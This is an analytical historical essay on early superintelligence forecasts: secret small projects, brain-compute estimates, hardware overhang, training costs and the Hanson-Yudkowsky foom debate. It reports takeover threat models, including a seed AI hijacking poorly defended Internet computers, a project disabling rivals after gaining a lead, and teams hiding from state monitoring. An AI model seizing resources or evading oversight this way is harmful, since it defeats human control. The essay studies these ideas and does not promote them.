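Both conditions are sensible, but they concern the difficulty of the design. A simple design can still need an enormous computer, and then the few people who understand it need someone to pay for the machine. Bostrom came closer to addressing this problem in the preceding chapter, on how quickly an AI might improve. When he wrote, a small project could easily get more computing power by spending a thousand times as much or by waiting a few years for prices to fall. But he thought the first machine to reach human level might come from "a large project involving pricey supercomputers", which would be expensive to enlarge. He used this to explain why he could not rule out a slow rise to superintelligence,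 and did not return to it when he discussed hackers.

He also doubted that a successful project would stay small. Once its system began to look promising, investors might offer more money. If its results were public, other groups would join the race. A project could therefore start with a few people and have a very large staff by the time it mattered. Whether a forecast of a small team was right would depend on when the team was counted.

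Bostrom measured a project's size in two ways, by the number of people who build the system and by the number whose wishes control whether it is built and how it is designed. The Manhattan Project employed about 130,000 people at its peak, most of them construction workers or building operators. The scientists and engineers who created the bomb answered to the US military, which answered to the government and ultimately to American voters, who were then about a tenth of the world's adults. A company with ten thousand engineers is small by the second measure if one person makes the decisions. Many fears about a small group shaping the future are about control, so they would remain even if the project needed a billion-dollar computing site.

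### Whether governments would notice

Bostrom thought powerful states might nationalise projects at home and acquire foreign ones by espionage, bribery, kidnapping or conquest, or destroy any they could not acquire. A private team would then have to finish before the authorities understood what it was doing, or hide.

In 2014 he saw little sign that intelligence agencies were looking very hard. He assumed they would start once prestigious scientists believed superintelligence might be close, and he thought how hard the task was would depend on its purpose. An agency could perhaps track the leading project by watching the several best-resourced ones, but to prevent all unauthorised work it would also have to watch many small groups and individuals, since any of them could make at least some progress.

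He wrote that AI research "requires only a personal computer" and that people could do some of the theory with pen and paper. That made it harder to monitor than whole brain emulation, which would need a lot of physical equipment. But he did not think the researchers would be very hard to find. Most capable people with a serious, long-standing interest in AGI would have published papers, spoken at conferences, posted on Internet forums or taken degrees at leading computer science departments. An agency could find others by mapping who communicated with whom.

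The small-team forecast usually required exceptional people, who tend to have reputations, and this counts against a secret project. Yudkowsky had been publishing his plans for years, for example, and Goertzel had published his design. A group that wanted to stay unknown would have to do without almost everyone who had publicly shown they could do the work, or explain why several of them had gone quiet at the same time.

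Bostrom thought a project that was secret from the start would be harder to catch. It could pose as an ordinary software company, and then only careful analysis of its code would expose it. That would take so many highly skilled people that an agency could examine only a few suspects this way, though he thought effective lie detectors would make the job much easier.

Bostrom thought intelligence agencies could also fail for reasons other than a project's secrecy. A breakthrough in AI might come without the steady advances that he expected before a brain emulation. Officials might avoid a subject that had become taboo or that they associated with hype and charlatans, and companies might lobby to protect a profitable business. Political leaders might ignore a correct warning. He recalled how much effort it took to interest Franklin Roosevelt in the atomic bomb. The physicist Leó Szilárd persuaded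 Eugene Wigner to persuade Albert Einstein to sign a letter to the president. Bostrom concluded that nobody could rule out a total intelligence failure, which was especially likely if the breakthrough came soon, before the issue was prominent.

So in 2014 he considered a hidden project possible mainly in the near future. His reasons applied less as AI became more prominent. He also thought that secrecy would be a handicap. A well-funded project involving many countries would have a good chance of finishing first, especially if its rivals had to stay small and secretive to escape detection.

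His monitoring argument does not fit well with his remark about supercomputers. If the final system needed a very expensive machine, agencies could look for that machine, much as they could look for brain emulation equipment. Someone may be able to come up with the idea on a personal computer, but an inspector could infer little from that about the computer needed to carry it out.

Bostrom also gave a reason why activists might plan mostly for small, unnoticed projects, even if they thought it more probable that states and other big players would end up in charge. He thought private individuals could do most to reduce the danger when big players were paying little attention. The number of pages written about small, unnoticed projects is therefore a poor measure of how likely the writers thought they were.

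### How far ahead a small project could get

A small project would matter to the rest of the world mainly if it could gain a decisive strategic advantage. Bostrom thought this depended first on how long the rise from human level to superintelligence took. If it took hours, days or weeks, the leading project would almost certainly finish before any other began. If it took many years or decades, several projects would probably go through it together, and none would necessarily get far ahead. For lengths of time in between, either outcome was possible.

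He compared these times with the gaps in six military and space races between the United States and the Soviet Union, including those for the atomic bomb, the first satellite and the first human in space. The runner-up was behind by roughly 49, 36, 4, 1, 4 and 60 months. All six races involved enormous government programmes, so they are weak evidence about what ten programmers could keep secret. Bostrom thought mathematical inventions might be closer to AI, because they need no new physical infrastructure. His best example of a hidden lead based on knowledge alone is public-key cryptography, which lets people who have never shared a secret key communicate securely. Academics discovered two of its central ideas in 1976 and 1978, but British government cryptographers had known them since the early 1970s and had not needed a project the size of the Manhattan Project to find them.

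Bostrom gives an example of how a modest lead could become decisive. An AI takes nine months to get from human level to the "crossover", the point at which it contributes more to its own improvement than its makers and the rest of the world combined, and three more months to become strongly superintelligent. A project with a six-month lead would reach strong superintelligence while its nearest rival was still three months short of the crossover, and would have time to disable that rival.

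He illustrated the speed-up with a simple model. A system improves at a rate equal to the effort applied to it divided by its "recalcitrance", meaning how hard it is to improve. He assumed that the people working on the system supply a constant total effort *c*, and that recalcitrance falls as 1/*I*, where *I* is the system's ability. Before the AI contributes much, its ability grows at the rate *cI*, and he chose *c* so that ability doubles every 18 months during this period. From the crossover, when the AI's own effort has grown to match *c*, the rate is (*c* + *I*)*I*. The next doubling takes 7.5 months, and ability grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months of the crossover.

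When *I* is much larger than *c*, human effort adds almost nothing, so it hardly matters whether ten people or ten thousand started the process. Before the crossover, though, progress depends mainly on human effort, and a large project can usually supply more of it. Bostrom pointed out that most of the world's researchers would not be working on the leader's system, so a small group might put more work into it than all of them. This does not show that the group could outwork a large rival with an equally good design. He offered the model only as an illustration and expected physical limits to stop the growth, perhaps sooner than the model implies.

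In an online reading group that Katja Grace led on the chapter (*Superintelligence 7*, 2014), participants questioned whether a small project could turn a lead into world power. One claim was that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become about 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the rest of the world. Diego Caleiro, a participant, thought this requirement was too high, because a project might not need half the world economy if it could gain control of the right part, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied that even a 10,000-fold increase would give the team only a modest share of world output, and that a thousandfold increase would leave it smaller than the world's militaries. He thought others were much more likely to seize a dominant firm's assets by force than the firm was to start stealing the world's resources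 without serious repercussions.

Christiano accepted that it would be dangerous if AI research suddenly went from a small part of the economy to most of its value, because a company with 0.01 per cent of the world's resources could then end up with 90 per cent. He thought this was not too likely, and otherwise saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional unless its abilities rose very quickly. Grace made a related point about the atomic bomb. The United States might have used it to dominate the world in 1945, but the country already had a large fraction of the world's power, and any small group involved in making the bomb would have found that much harder.

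### Contemporaries who expected many builders

Some people writing about AI in the same years did not expect a small private project to decide the outcome. *International cooperation vs. AI arms race*, an essay from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, thought powerful militaries were unlikely to let private AI research continue indefinitely. It expected the US military to seize such a project sooner or later, even from a large company like Google or Goldman Sachs, unless the military had already got ahead in secret. The essay also cited Sam Altman, later the head of OpenAI, who thought governments would probably have more resources than any private company once they became serious about superhuman AI.

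The essay listed some exceptions to its forecast about states. A sudden foom might catch everyone unprepared, developers might stay underground for long enough, or they might move to a country where nobody could take them over. The essay expected hiding to become harder as government surveillance improved. Bostrom also thought a hidden project was possible.

Others doubted that any single project would be enough, whoever owned it. Hanson argued for a dispersed effort in which many groups improved many systems and traded what they learned. J. Storrs Hall, who wrote about nanotechnology and AI, thought a newly made AGI would gain little by working on itself alone. It could better keep up with the rest of society by doing what it was good at and trading for everything else, as people and companies do. Hall was only partly reassured by this, because a community of AGIs trading with one another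 could still leave humans behind.

The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen went further. He considered it exceedingly unlikely that a single stand-alone computer would become superintelligent, because he thought a society of many minds always outperforms an individual one. He expected superintelligence to come from systems that connected and improved the intelligence of everyone on Earth, which he called the "global brain". This is close to Vinge's idea of a network that wakes up. Heylighen's argument has an obvious weakness as an objection to a single project, because one AI could run on many machines and contain many cooperating copies of itself. But those copies would need computers too, so a hidden project would need enough space for many machines.

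## How much computing power did they think a mind needed?

Whether a small project can pay for its computers, or hide them, depends on how much computing power a mind needs. Nobody had built one, so most writers started from the brain and estimated how fast a computer would have to be to match it. Their 1998 estimates differed by a factor of a thousand. Ten years later Yudkowsky guessed that an ordinary desktop computer might be enough, which was less than one ten-thousandth of the lowest 1998 estimate. Nearly all of these figures describe the speed needed to run a finished mind. They leave out the computation needed to create one, which is far larger for today's AI models.

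### Moravec and the retina

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, had spent years writing programs that let robots see. He used that experience to convert nerve tissue into computing power, starting with the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Biologists understood the retina well, and robot vision programs already did a similar job. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, reasoned as follows:

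1. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, and each one reports an edge or a movement in its own small patch of the image. The retina processes about ten images a second, which makes ten million detections.
2. A robot vision program needs about 100 computer instructions for each detection. Matching the retina therefore takes a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second).
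3. The brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. Matching the whole brain should therefore take 100 million MIPS, which is 10¹⁴ instructions a second.

The last step is the weakest because it assumes that a cubic centimetre of brain does as much computing as a cubic centimetre of retina, and that programmers could imitate the rest of the brain as efficiently as they imitate edge detection. The estimate also depends heavily on the measure used for scaling. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec recalled that an earlier version, scaled by number of neurons, gave 10¹³, a tenth of the later figure. The neuron counts in his 1998 chapter, 100 million for the retina and 100 billion for the brain, would give only 10¹².

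Moravec's figure of 10¹⁴ instructions a second was for very efficient programs that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons do together. He did not think it was enough to simulate a brain neuron by neuron. It allows each neuron 1,000 instructions a second, while a real neuron can produce 1,000 finely timed pulses in that time.

The best supercomputers of 1998 could already run at a few million MIPS, within a factor of a hundred of his target, but they cost tens of millions of dollars. He doubted that anyone would tie up a rare $20 million machine to develop one imitation human when millions of real ones were available at little cost, so he thought AI research would have to wait for cheaper computers.

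In a passage that Bostrom quoted, Moravec described how AI researchers had been stuck with about 1 MIPS for decades because their budgets fell as fast as computers improved. They used $10 million supercomputers in the 1960s, $1 million machines in the 1970s and $10,000 workstations by the late 1980s. By the 1990s, many worked on personal computers that cost a few thousand dollars. Someone who had watched this happen had reason to expect the first AGI to run on inexpensive hardware. But that expectation depended on how much people would be willing to spend, and companies now spend far more than $20 million on a single training run.

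### Bostrom's range

Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, took Moravec's 10¹⁴ operations a second as a low estimate and calculated a high one by counting signals in the brain. He assumed 10¹¹ neurons, 5,000 synapses (connections between neurons) for each neuron, 100 signals a second at each synapse, and five bits of information in each signal. The product is 2.5 × 10¹⁷, which he gave as 10¹⁷ operations a second. He thought the true figure could not be much higher. It might be much lower, he thought, because the brain often needs large groups of neurons to fire together before a signal stands out from the noise.

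He then used Moore's law, the observation that computing power doubles every year or two, to work out when computers would be fast enough. The fastest supercomputer in December 1997 did 1.5 × 10¹² operations a second. With a doubling time of 12 to 18 months, the best machines would reach the low estimate between 2004 and 2008 and the high one between 2015 and 2024. AI researchers might wait up to ten more years for a machine that powerful.

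These dates assumed a large budget. In an August 2000 postscript, Bostrom wrote that the relevant measure was how much computing power one could buy for, say, $100 million. That sum was about a thousand times what Yudkowsky wanted in order to start work on his *Plan to Singularity*.

Bostrom also saw a problem with the low estimate. To reach it, programmers would have to replace each group of a thousand neurons with something simpler that did the same job. Unless they could work out the replacements without first building a whole brain, they could do this only after human-level AI already existed. The first such AI might then need close to 10¹⁷ operations a second, even if later ones needed only a thousandth as much. A group with little money would therefore have a better chance of building a later AI than the first one, but that would not help it if the first group to succeed took everything.

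By October 2005 IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, well past Moravec's figure. Bostrom recorded this in another postscript and noted that there had been no dramatic breakthrough in general AI. This doesn't refute Moravec, since nobody had a program that could test whether the machine was powerful enough. Either a mind needed more computing power than he had thought, or, as Yudkowsky believed, the power was there and the right program was missing.

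### Yudkowsky's falling estimates

Yudkowsky had earlier been less sure. *Singularity Analysis* (Yudkowsky, 1998) gave two estimates, a thousandfold apart, of the computing power needed to create a seed AI. If human programmers were clumsier than the process that wires the brain, even a crude, almost unconscious seed AI might need a hundred times the brain's power. It might take up a tenth of the worldwide Internet of twenty years later and still run extremely slowly. If programmers were better than that process, a tenth of the brain's power might be enough, and the seed AI could perhaps run across the Internet of 1998 or on a single supercomputer twenty years later. He thought it improbable that any human could write one for a Mac Plus, a 1980s home computer that ran at about half a MIPS.

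In the mailing-list post *What's in store for 2008?* (January 2001), Jim Fehlinger asked why Yudkowsky had moved his date for the Singularity from 2025 to 2008, and whether he was counting on a software breakthrough or radically new hardware. Fehlinger himself hoped for new hardware. He expected the ordinary technology of 2008 to be too crude for intelligence, even with every computer on the planet joined together.

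Yudkowsky replied that he used to picture the whole human race networking its computers to build the seed AI, but had now "figured out how to build the darn thing myself on a Beowulf network", a set of ordinary computers linked to work as one. The brain's neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, so it has to do an enormous number of things at once to work fast enough. He now argued that much of this parallel work goes into operations that a faster machine could do one after another with far less computation. A spreadsheet would also need massive parallel power if it ran on a 200-hertz processor. He therefore cut his estimate by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. The next day he gave his earlier figure as 10¹⁷ operations a second, which puts the new one between 10¹³ and 10¹⁴.

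The argument is sound for some tasks. A fast computer can find a name in an alphabetical list of a million by checking the middle name, discarding half the list and repeating, which takes about twenty comparisons. Each comparison depends on the result of the one before, so a machine with time for only one step would have to make all million comparisons at once, which is 50,000 times the work. But a program that looks for edges in an image of a million points has to examine every point, however fast the processor is. The saving therefore depends on how much of thinking resembles the alphabetical search, which Yudkowsky did not estimate in his message.

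There is also a danger of counting the same saving twice. Moravec's figure came from efficient programs on fast processors, and it was already a thousandth of Bostrom's, which came from counting signals. Yudkowsky's cut brought his own estimate down to about Moravec's starting figure.

Samantha Atkins, another member of the list, asked where she could read a write-up of the theory, with evidence and preferably some peer review, and asked for the project's development, funding and staffing plans. Yudkowsky answered that he had said he thought he knew how to build a seed AI, not that he had written it down, obtained funding or hired engineers. He said he was not making a career out of the argument about neurons, and had not made one out of the 10¹⁷ estimate. He saw his job as picking the best available argument and basing his best guess on it. That is a reasonable way to form an opinion, but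 he was also changing the institute's plans at about this time, and cutting the estimate a thousandfold or more makes a private project look much more affordable.

Even the lower figure required a sizeable cluster of computers. *Early retirement how soon*, a document from the Foresight Institute, quotes a later remark by Moravec that personal computers in 2008 roughly matched a brain weighing a tenth of a gram. The human brain weighs 15,000 times as much. On that scale, Yudkowsky would have needed roughly 1,500 to 15,000 computers in 2008 to reach his new estimate. At an assumed $1,000 each, they would have cost $1.5 million to $15 million. A seed AI could begin with fewer, because he intended it to start below human level.

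By December 2008 Yudkowsky's estimate was much lower. Commenting on Hanson's blog post about nanotechnology, *Whither Manufacturing?* (2008), he discussed Moravec's old calculation that the supercomputers of 2008 would have human-equivalent power. He suspected that Moravec had overestimated how much power was needed. He wrote that one could probably build a mind roughly as formidable as a human's on a desktop computer of the day, "or maybe even a desktop computer from 1996". He reasoned that evolution had not designed the brain very cleverly and that slow neurons must make its methods terribly inefficient. He called the estimate very rough, with "no real numbers behind it".

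The table puts the estimates on one scale. Yudkowsky wrote in terms of desktop computers and gave no number of operations, so the last two rows convert his desktops into operations using Moravec's figures for personal computers.

| Estimate | Operations per second | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| *Robot Predictions Evolution*, earlier figure | 10¹³ | Retina, scaled up by number of neurons |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10¹⁴ | Retina, scaled up by volume |
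| Bostrom, 1998 | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ | Moravec's figure, and a count of signals between neurons |
| Yudkowsky, before 2001 | 10¹⁷ | Not explained in his messages |
| Yudkowsky, January 2001 | 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ | The figure above, reduced because neurons are slow |
| Yudkowsky, desktop of 2008 | About 7 × 10⁹ | A guess |
| Yudkowsky, desktop of 1996 | Between 3 × 10⁷ and 10⁸ | A guess |

Yudkowsky's estimates fell by a factor of more than a billion from highest to lowest, and no experiment prompted any of the changes. His desktop guess is also a different kind of claim from the others. He wrote that "one could build" such a mind, which describes the most efficient program that someone who fully understood minds might write. The first people to succeed would understand much less and would probably need a much bigger computer, so even a correct desktop guess would not help anyone plan a budget.

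Yudkowsky's estimates were low, and he also thought hardware explained little of the progress in AI. In *Hard Takeoff*, an essay dated the same day as Hanson's post, he called hardware improvement "in some ways the least interesting factor" in an AI's rise. He wrote that he would not fear Cyc, a large hand-built database of facts and rules, even if it ran on a computer the size of the Moon. He thought Moore's law was largely a distraction for anyone trying to predict AGI, since a good design would need little computing power and adding more would not do much to help a bad one.

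### Hardware overhang

If computers were already fast enough, they would keep getting cheaper while researchers looked for the right program. Several writers called the resulting surplus a hardware overhang. Carl Shulman and the Oxford researcher Anders Sandberg gave the clearest account of it in a 2010 conference paper, *Implications of a software-limited singularity*. The paper examined the common argument that cheap hardware as powerful as the brain would lead to human-level AI within a couple of decades.

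They had doubts about the link between computing power and machine intelligence. Sandberg wrote in *Why early singularities are softer* (2010) that hardware had improved a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science had grown twentyfold, but machine intelligence had not improved as radically. Better hardware did help with chess, text processing and computer vision, but better software often seemed to produce bigger jumps. Perhaps progress in AI depended on rare insights that nobody could hurry. Sandberg wrote that ten thousand people working for one year probably could not beat a thousand people working on the same thing for ten years.

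Sandberg and Shulman then compared two possible histories. If hardware is the obstacle, the first human-level AI will appear as soon as somebody can barely afford to run it, on the future equivalent of a top supercomputer or Google's servers. Little computing power will be left for extra copies, and further growth will have to wait for more hardware. If software is the obstacle, hardware will keep improving long past the level a mind needs. When somebody finally finds the program, they can immediately run it very fast or in many copies, and AI's rise may be sudden. They concluded that an early singularity would probably be gradual and a late one sudden.

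They were writing about speed, but the second history also favours a small team. Suppose the first computer able to run a mind costs $100 million, and its price halves every 18 months. If the program is ready when the computer goes on sale, only a government or a very rich company can afford to run it. If the program takes another fifteen years, the computer will cost about $100,000, which the Singularity Institute could have raised. After thirty years it will cost about $100. In the first history, whichever organisation owns the largest computers builds AGI first. Anyone who expected a small team to win was therefore assuming that software would remain the obstacle long after computers were powerful enough.

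People at the institute did make that bet. Salamon (2011), a researcher there, wrote that most AI researchers suspected software was the bottleneck. She argued that if they were right, the hardware of the time might run the first AIs much faster than human speed. Salamon and her colleague Luke Muehlhauser called this surplus a "computing overhang" in a 2012 book chapter, *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*. The wiki entry *Computing overhang*, which cites the chapter, adds a reason to expect one even before computers can imitate a brain in detail. Evolution produced the brain's methods under its own peculiar pressures, so they are very unlikely to be the most efficient available. Yudkowsky suspected another overhang in the speed of ordinary processors. In *Hard Takeoff*, he wrote that a correctly designed program on a midsize cluster could think much faster than a person, even if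 the cluster performed fewer total operations than a brain.

An overhang makes the hardware affordable to a small team, but a rich company can buy the same computers and many more. If Sandberg was right that extra researchers add little speed, the company gains less from its large staff. However, he compared a thousand people with ten thousand, so his claim may not hold for a team of ten. The small team also still has to find the missing insight before the company does.

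The evidence for a software bottleneck was also weaker than it looked. Hardware had improved a billionfold since 1970, but most AI researchers had not been using it. By Moravec's account, they were still working with about 1 MIPS in the late 1980s, so their machines had barely improved for roughly half that time. *Robot Predictions Evolution* reports that the computing power available to robotics began to grow around 1990, reaching 100 MIPS on expensive workstations by the middle of the decade, and that robots began to succeed at tasks such as driving long distances at speed. This suggests that AI had been short of hardware for years, and that people had mistaken the shortage for a lack of ideas.

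### Training costs far more than running

All the figures in the table are speeds, so they leave out the total computation needed for training. It is easy to work out how much this matters for a typical large language model.

Take a model with 10¹¹ parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, and train it on 10¹³ tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To process one token, the model does about one multiplication and one addition for each parameter, or 2 FLOP. During training the computer must also work out how to adjust every parameter, which takes about twice as much again. That makes 6 FLOP per parameter per token, and the whole training run comes to

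6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Running the finished model takes 2 FLOP per parameter per token. If it produces ten tokens a second, somewhat faster than people talk, it needs

2 × 10¹¹ × 10 = 2 × 10¹² FLOP per second.

Dividing the first figure by the second shows that a computer just fast enough to run the model at that speed would need 3 × 10¹² seconds, or about 95,000 years, to train it. A smaller machine that does 10¹¹ FLOP per second could still run the model at a slow but usable rate of one token every two seconds, but would need about 1.9 million years to train it.

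If an instruction is roughly equal to a FLOP, a machine running at Moravec's brain estimate of 10¹⁴ operations a second would need 1,900 years for the training run, and finishing in 100 days would take nearly 7,000 of them. At Bostrom's upper figure of 10¹⁷, one machine would need a little under two years. His high estimate would therefore have been a fair guide to the size of computer that training requires, although he derived it from the speed of a finished brain. All these times are minimums, because they assume that the computers never sit idle and that the developers get everything right on the first attempt.

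Moravec came closest to anticipating this. In the same 1998 chapter, he pointed out that developers had trained the speech-recognition programs of the day for months or years, but that each customer's copy was "born" fully educated. He expected robot makers to do the same, using large computers at the factory, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as the one in each robot, to process the training material and copy the results into the robots. If the robot had his 10¹⁴ operations a second, the factory would have 10¹⁷, enough to complete the example above in under two years. He didn't include the factory's computers in his estimate of what human-level AI would require, and people who quoted the 10¹⁴ mostly left them out too. Bostrom noted that the time needed to train a neural network with the usual method rose dramatically with its size, and that one AI could copy another's training, but he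 gave no figure for training.

Seed AI designers had a reason to ignore training, because they did not plan to do any on this scale. But a program that redesigns itself has to generate and test new designs, which also takes computing power. In *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky imagined an AI running on a thousand processors and improving so slowly that it would need fifty years to make the changes it had already planned. He proposed that the AI could take over poorly defended computers on the Internet, or legally rent more. He thus accepted that a small team might be able to start a seed AI on its own hardware but need far more to finish it.

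The best reply to the training calculation is that it describes one method, and a better one might learn from much less data. In the example, the 95,000 years depend on the number of tokens the model must learn from, not on the model's size, because doubling the number of parameters doubles the computation for both training and running. If a new method needed 10⁹ tokens instead of 10¹³, training would take as much computation as running the model for nine and a half years. A machine with Moravec's 10¹⁴ operations a second could finish it in about ten weeks, but the computer that does 10¹¹ FLOP per second would still need 190 years.

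The brain shows that such learning is possible. A person reading ten tokens a second without sleeping would need more than 30,000 years to read 10¹³ tokens. People become competent adults in about twenty years, though they also learn from what they see and touch. Whether the brain also uses less computation depends on whose estimate is right. Twenty years of life come to about 6 × 10²² operations at Moravec's estimate of 10¹⁴ a second, which is a hundredth of the training run, but at Bostrom's 10¹⁷ they come to ten times the training run.

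Moravec pointed out that the human genome holds only a few billion bits and so cannot specify the connections of 100 billion neurons one by one, which partly answers the objection that evolution did most of the brain's training before birth. Bostrom made a similar point with an experiment that sent visual signals to the part of newborn ferrets' brains that normally handles hearing, which then became sensitive to visual features. If most of a mind comes from experience, its initial program could be short enough for a few people to write. Evolution may still have needed an immense search to find that program, and a small team would have to find it with much less searching. The team would also have to give the AI its experience, so the less they wrote by hand, the more their computing needs would depend on how efficiently it learned. Byrnes and others still expect a method that needs far less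 computing power, but in the 1990s and 2000s nobody could have known whether the first successful method would need little enough for a small team.

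## Why did they think one small project could outrun the world?

Cheap hardware would have helped large companies as well as small teams, so anyone who expected a small team to win needed a reason why one project would outpace all the others combined. Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson argued about this in late 2008 on Overcoming Bias, the blog they then shared, and again on 29 June 2011 before an audience at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) includes both exchanges and a summary by Kaj Sotala.

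Hanson and Yudkowsky both thought that machine intelligence would more likely than not arrive within a century, and that somebody should be working on how to make it friendly. They disagreed most about the chance that a single hand-coded AI would go suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put it below 1 per cent and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10 per cent. Yudkowsky remarked that most critics of foom objected to the speed, while Hanson objected to the idea that it would be local. Hanson was willing to believe that the world economy might one day double every month or faster, but he expected most of the world to speed up together.

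In the debate at Jane Street, Yudkowsky defended the scenario of a team in a basement. He said in his closing remarks that "the key driver of change looks more like somebody builds a prototype" than like a large industry slowly improving as advances leak out of its member firms. The audience favoured his side by 45 votes to 40 before the debate but opposed it by 33 to 32 afterwards. Hanson gave his win little weight because he thought contrarians usually win such debates.

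### A few deep insights

Yudkowsky thought that building a mind would take a fairly small number of discoveries. He had looked through an encyclopedia of cognitive science and a book by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which he credited with a real insight into causality. He guessed that about ten more insights of that size were missing. He was sure the number wasn't one or a thousand, and doubted that it was a hundred. He admitted that this estimate was among the more intuitive parts of his case.

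He also had some evidence from biology. The human genome holds about 750 megabytes, and he took at least 90 per cent of that to be junk. The rest has to specify the whole body, so he judged the brain to be simpler than the Windows Vista operating system. The human and chimpanzee lines split only five million years ago. Chimpanzees share about 95 per cent of human DNA and have almost all the same brain areas, but they don't do science. A modest change in design had apparently made an enormous difference, and he thought programmers might come across a similar change.

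The genome limits how long the description of a brain can be, but it is much weaker evidence of how many ideas a person would need to write such a description, because evolution produced the genome without using ideas.

Hanson distinguished a mind's architecture, meaning its most important and least modular features, from its content, meaning the many small things it knows and can do. He thought content mattered far more, and compared a mind to New York. Someone could lay out a better-planned city in the desert, but few people would move there, because New York's value is spread over thousands of details that nobody fully understands. Yudkowsky replied that intelligence was more like a car, a machine that somebody builds to do a particular job.

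Hanson had two answers to the chimpanzee comparison. The first was that chimpanzees hold no jobs in human society largely because, like most animals, they won't take orders. When Yudkowsky asked whether a domesticated chimpanzee would make a good scientist, Hanson could only reply that many laboratory roles don't need much intelligence. His second answer, about culture, was better. Language let humans save knowledge that other animals lose when they die, and this could explain most of the gap even if human brains aren't much better designed. If so, the comparison shows what happened when a species first began to accumulate knowledge. An AI would need some other gain of the same size, and Hanson wanted to know what it was.

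They also drew opposite lessons from Eurisko, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat. It solved problems with rules of thumb and could rewrite the rules, including the rules for rewriting rules. For example, it changed "investigate extreme cases" into "investigate cases close to extremes". After a while, though, it found no more useful changes. Lenat concluded that the program had too little knowledge, and went on to build Cyc, the hand-made database of facts. Hanson agreed. Yudkowsky pointed out that Cyc, despite its added knowledge, seemed to work less well than Eurisko had. Hanson answered that perhaps Cyc still had too little knowledge. This sort of evidence was unlikely to refute either position, since there is always more knowledge to add and there may always be another insight to find.

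Hanson calculated how much a series of insights would improve an existing AI. If it found twenty, and each doubled its effectiveness, it would become 2²⁰, or about a million, times as effective. Ten insights would give the same increase if each quadrupled its effectiveness. He thought even that would not be enough for one AI to take over the world.

Yudkowsky's ten were the insights needed to build an AI at all, so this sum does not refute him. But he used the numbers loosely. He once said an AI might need only one or two architectural insights to pull ahead, and another time that his own side might have five while industry published the other ten. The last version favours a small team most, because the team would only have to find what everyone else had missed.

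### A program that rewrites itself

Yudkowsky expected most of the later growth to come from recursion. Suppose a programmer asks an AI to find a better method of storing and retrieving memories. If the AI's own memory uses the old method, it can install the new one in itself and start on the next problem with a better memory. People have improved their tools and invented science, but always with brain circuits that evolved by natural selection and that nobody could edit.

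Yudkowsky compared an AI improving itself with reinvesting the interest on a bond. If the owner spends the interest, the total received after time *t* is *y* = *mt*, a straight line. If the owner reinvests it, the growth rate depends on what has already accumulated, d*y*/d*t* = *my*, and the total grows exponentially. Over fifty years, a $100 bond at 10 per cent pays $500 to an owner who spends the interest, and about $11,600 to one who reinvests it at the same rate. Yudkowsky used the comparison to argue that past growth was a poor guide to the future, which would contain a feedback loop that the past did not. He did not believe anyone could write down and solve the equation for a real AI.

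Feedback can also stop after one round. An optimising compiler is a program that makes other programs run faster. If a programmer runs it on its own code, it may become 50 per cent faster, but the faster version makes the same changes as the slow one, so a second pass brings no further speedup. Yudkowsky concluded that a self-improving AI should "either flatline or blow up". It would improve at a pace people could comfortably follow only if its returns diminished at just the right rate.

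He had another argument for speed. A two-gigahertz processor performs about 10¹⁵ steps in a week and 10¹⁹ in a century. Someone with no idea how many steps an AI needs to become superintelligent has little reason to expect the answer to fall between those numbers, so the rise should take less than a week or more than a century. Hanson was unpersuaded. People do have some idea of how long the rise might take, because if an improvement has to wait for a long experiment or a new chip factory, it will take at least as long as they do, which is commonly between a week and a century.

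### UberTool and Douglas Engelbart

Hanson opened the 2008 debate with an imaginary company, UberTool Corp, which has identified a set of tools that can improve one another and plans to spend millions on repeatedly improving them. It may sell some minor patents, but it keeps the main advances to itself until its costs are low enough that it can suddenly enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince a venture capitalist that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. If nothing would, he asked, why should a small team with an AI be any more believable?

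The closest real case he knew of was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to make people better at thinking, and so better at improving computers. His team built a working hypertext system. In 1968 Engelbart showed a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco the mouse, video conferencing and interactive text. He lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Although its members had used tools years ahead of anyone else's, they had not become radically more productive, even at making tools.

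Hanson doubted that travelling forward in time to see a modern computer demonstrated would have helped Engelbart much. He wrote that a few key ideas aren't enough to make a useful tool, which also needs "thousands of small insights that usually accumulate from a large community" of builders and users. A team in a basement cuts itself off from that community.

Yudkowsky agreed that UberTool would fail, though he gave a different reason. Engelbart could improve what people did at a keyboard but not their brains. If he expected his software to make a writer 20 per cent more productive, but overestimated tenfold how much of writing is struggling with the typewriter, the real gain would be 2 per cent. The writer's brain would still have to come up with the good sentences and arguments. Such a small gain would do very little to help anyone design the next version of the software. Yudkowsky thought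 the outcome could be different if UberTool were itself a mind and could take over more and more of the thinking that the outside world did for it.

Yudkowsky had suggested that modern computers made office workers only 10 per cent more productive than in 1950, which Hanson found hard to believe. Yudkowsky answered that he was counting only improvements that people can reinvest in making better tools. The distinction is fair, but it makes the figure very hard to check.

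Engelbart's failure fits both explanations, but it is evidence against the view that a head start in a self-improving technology is enough to outrun the world. Yudkowsky's case depended on AI being different in kind from every earlier tool. He had to argue for that difference from theory because the self-improving programs he could cite had all stalled.

### When improvements die out and when they grow

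Sotala's summary in Hanson and Yudkowsky gives the arithmetic behind this reply. Improving one part of a system by 50 per cent raises the whole system's performance by only 2.5 per cent if that part supplies 5 per cent of the performance, but by 25 per cent if it supplies half. Yudkowsky had made a similar calculation for a firm that takes nearly all its technology from outside. If the firm produces only 1 per cent of the progress it uses, becoming 50 per cent better at producing it raises the firm's overall progress by 0.5 per cent.

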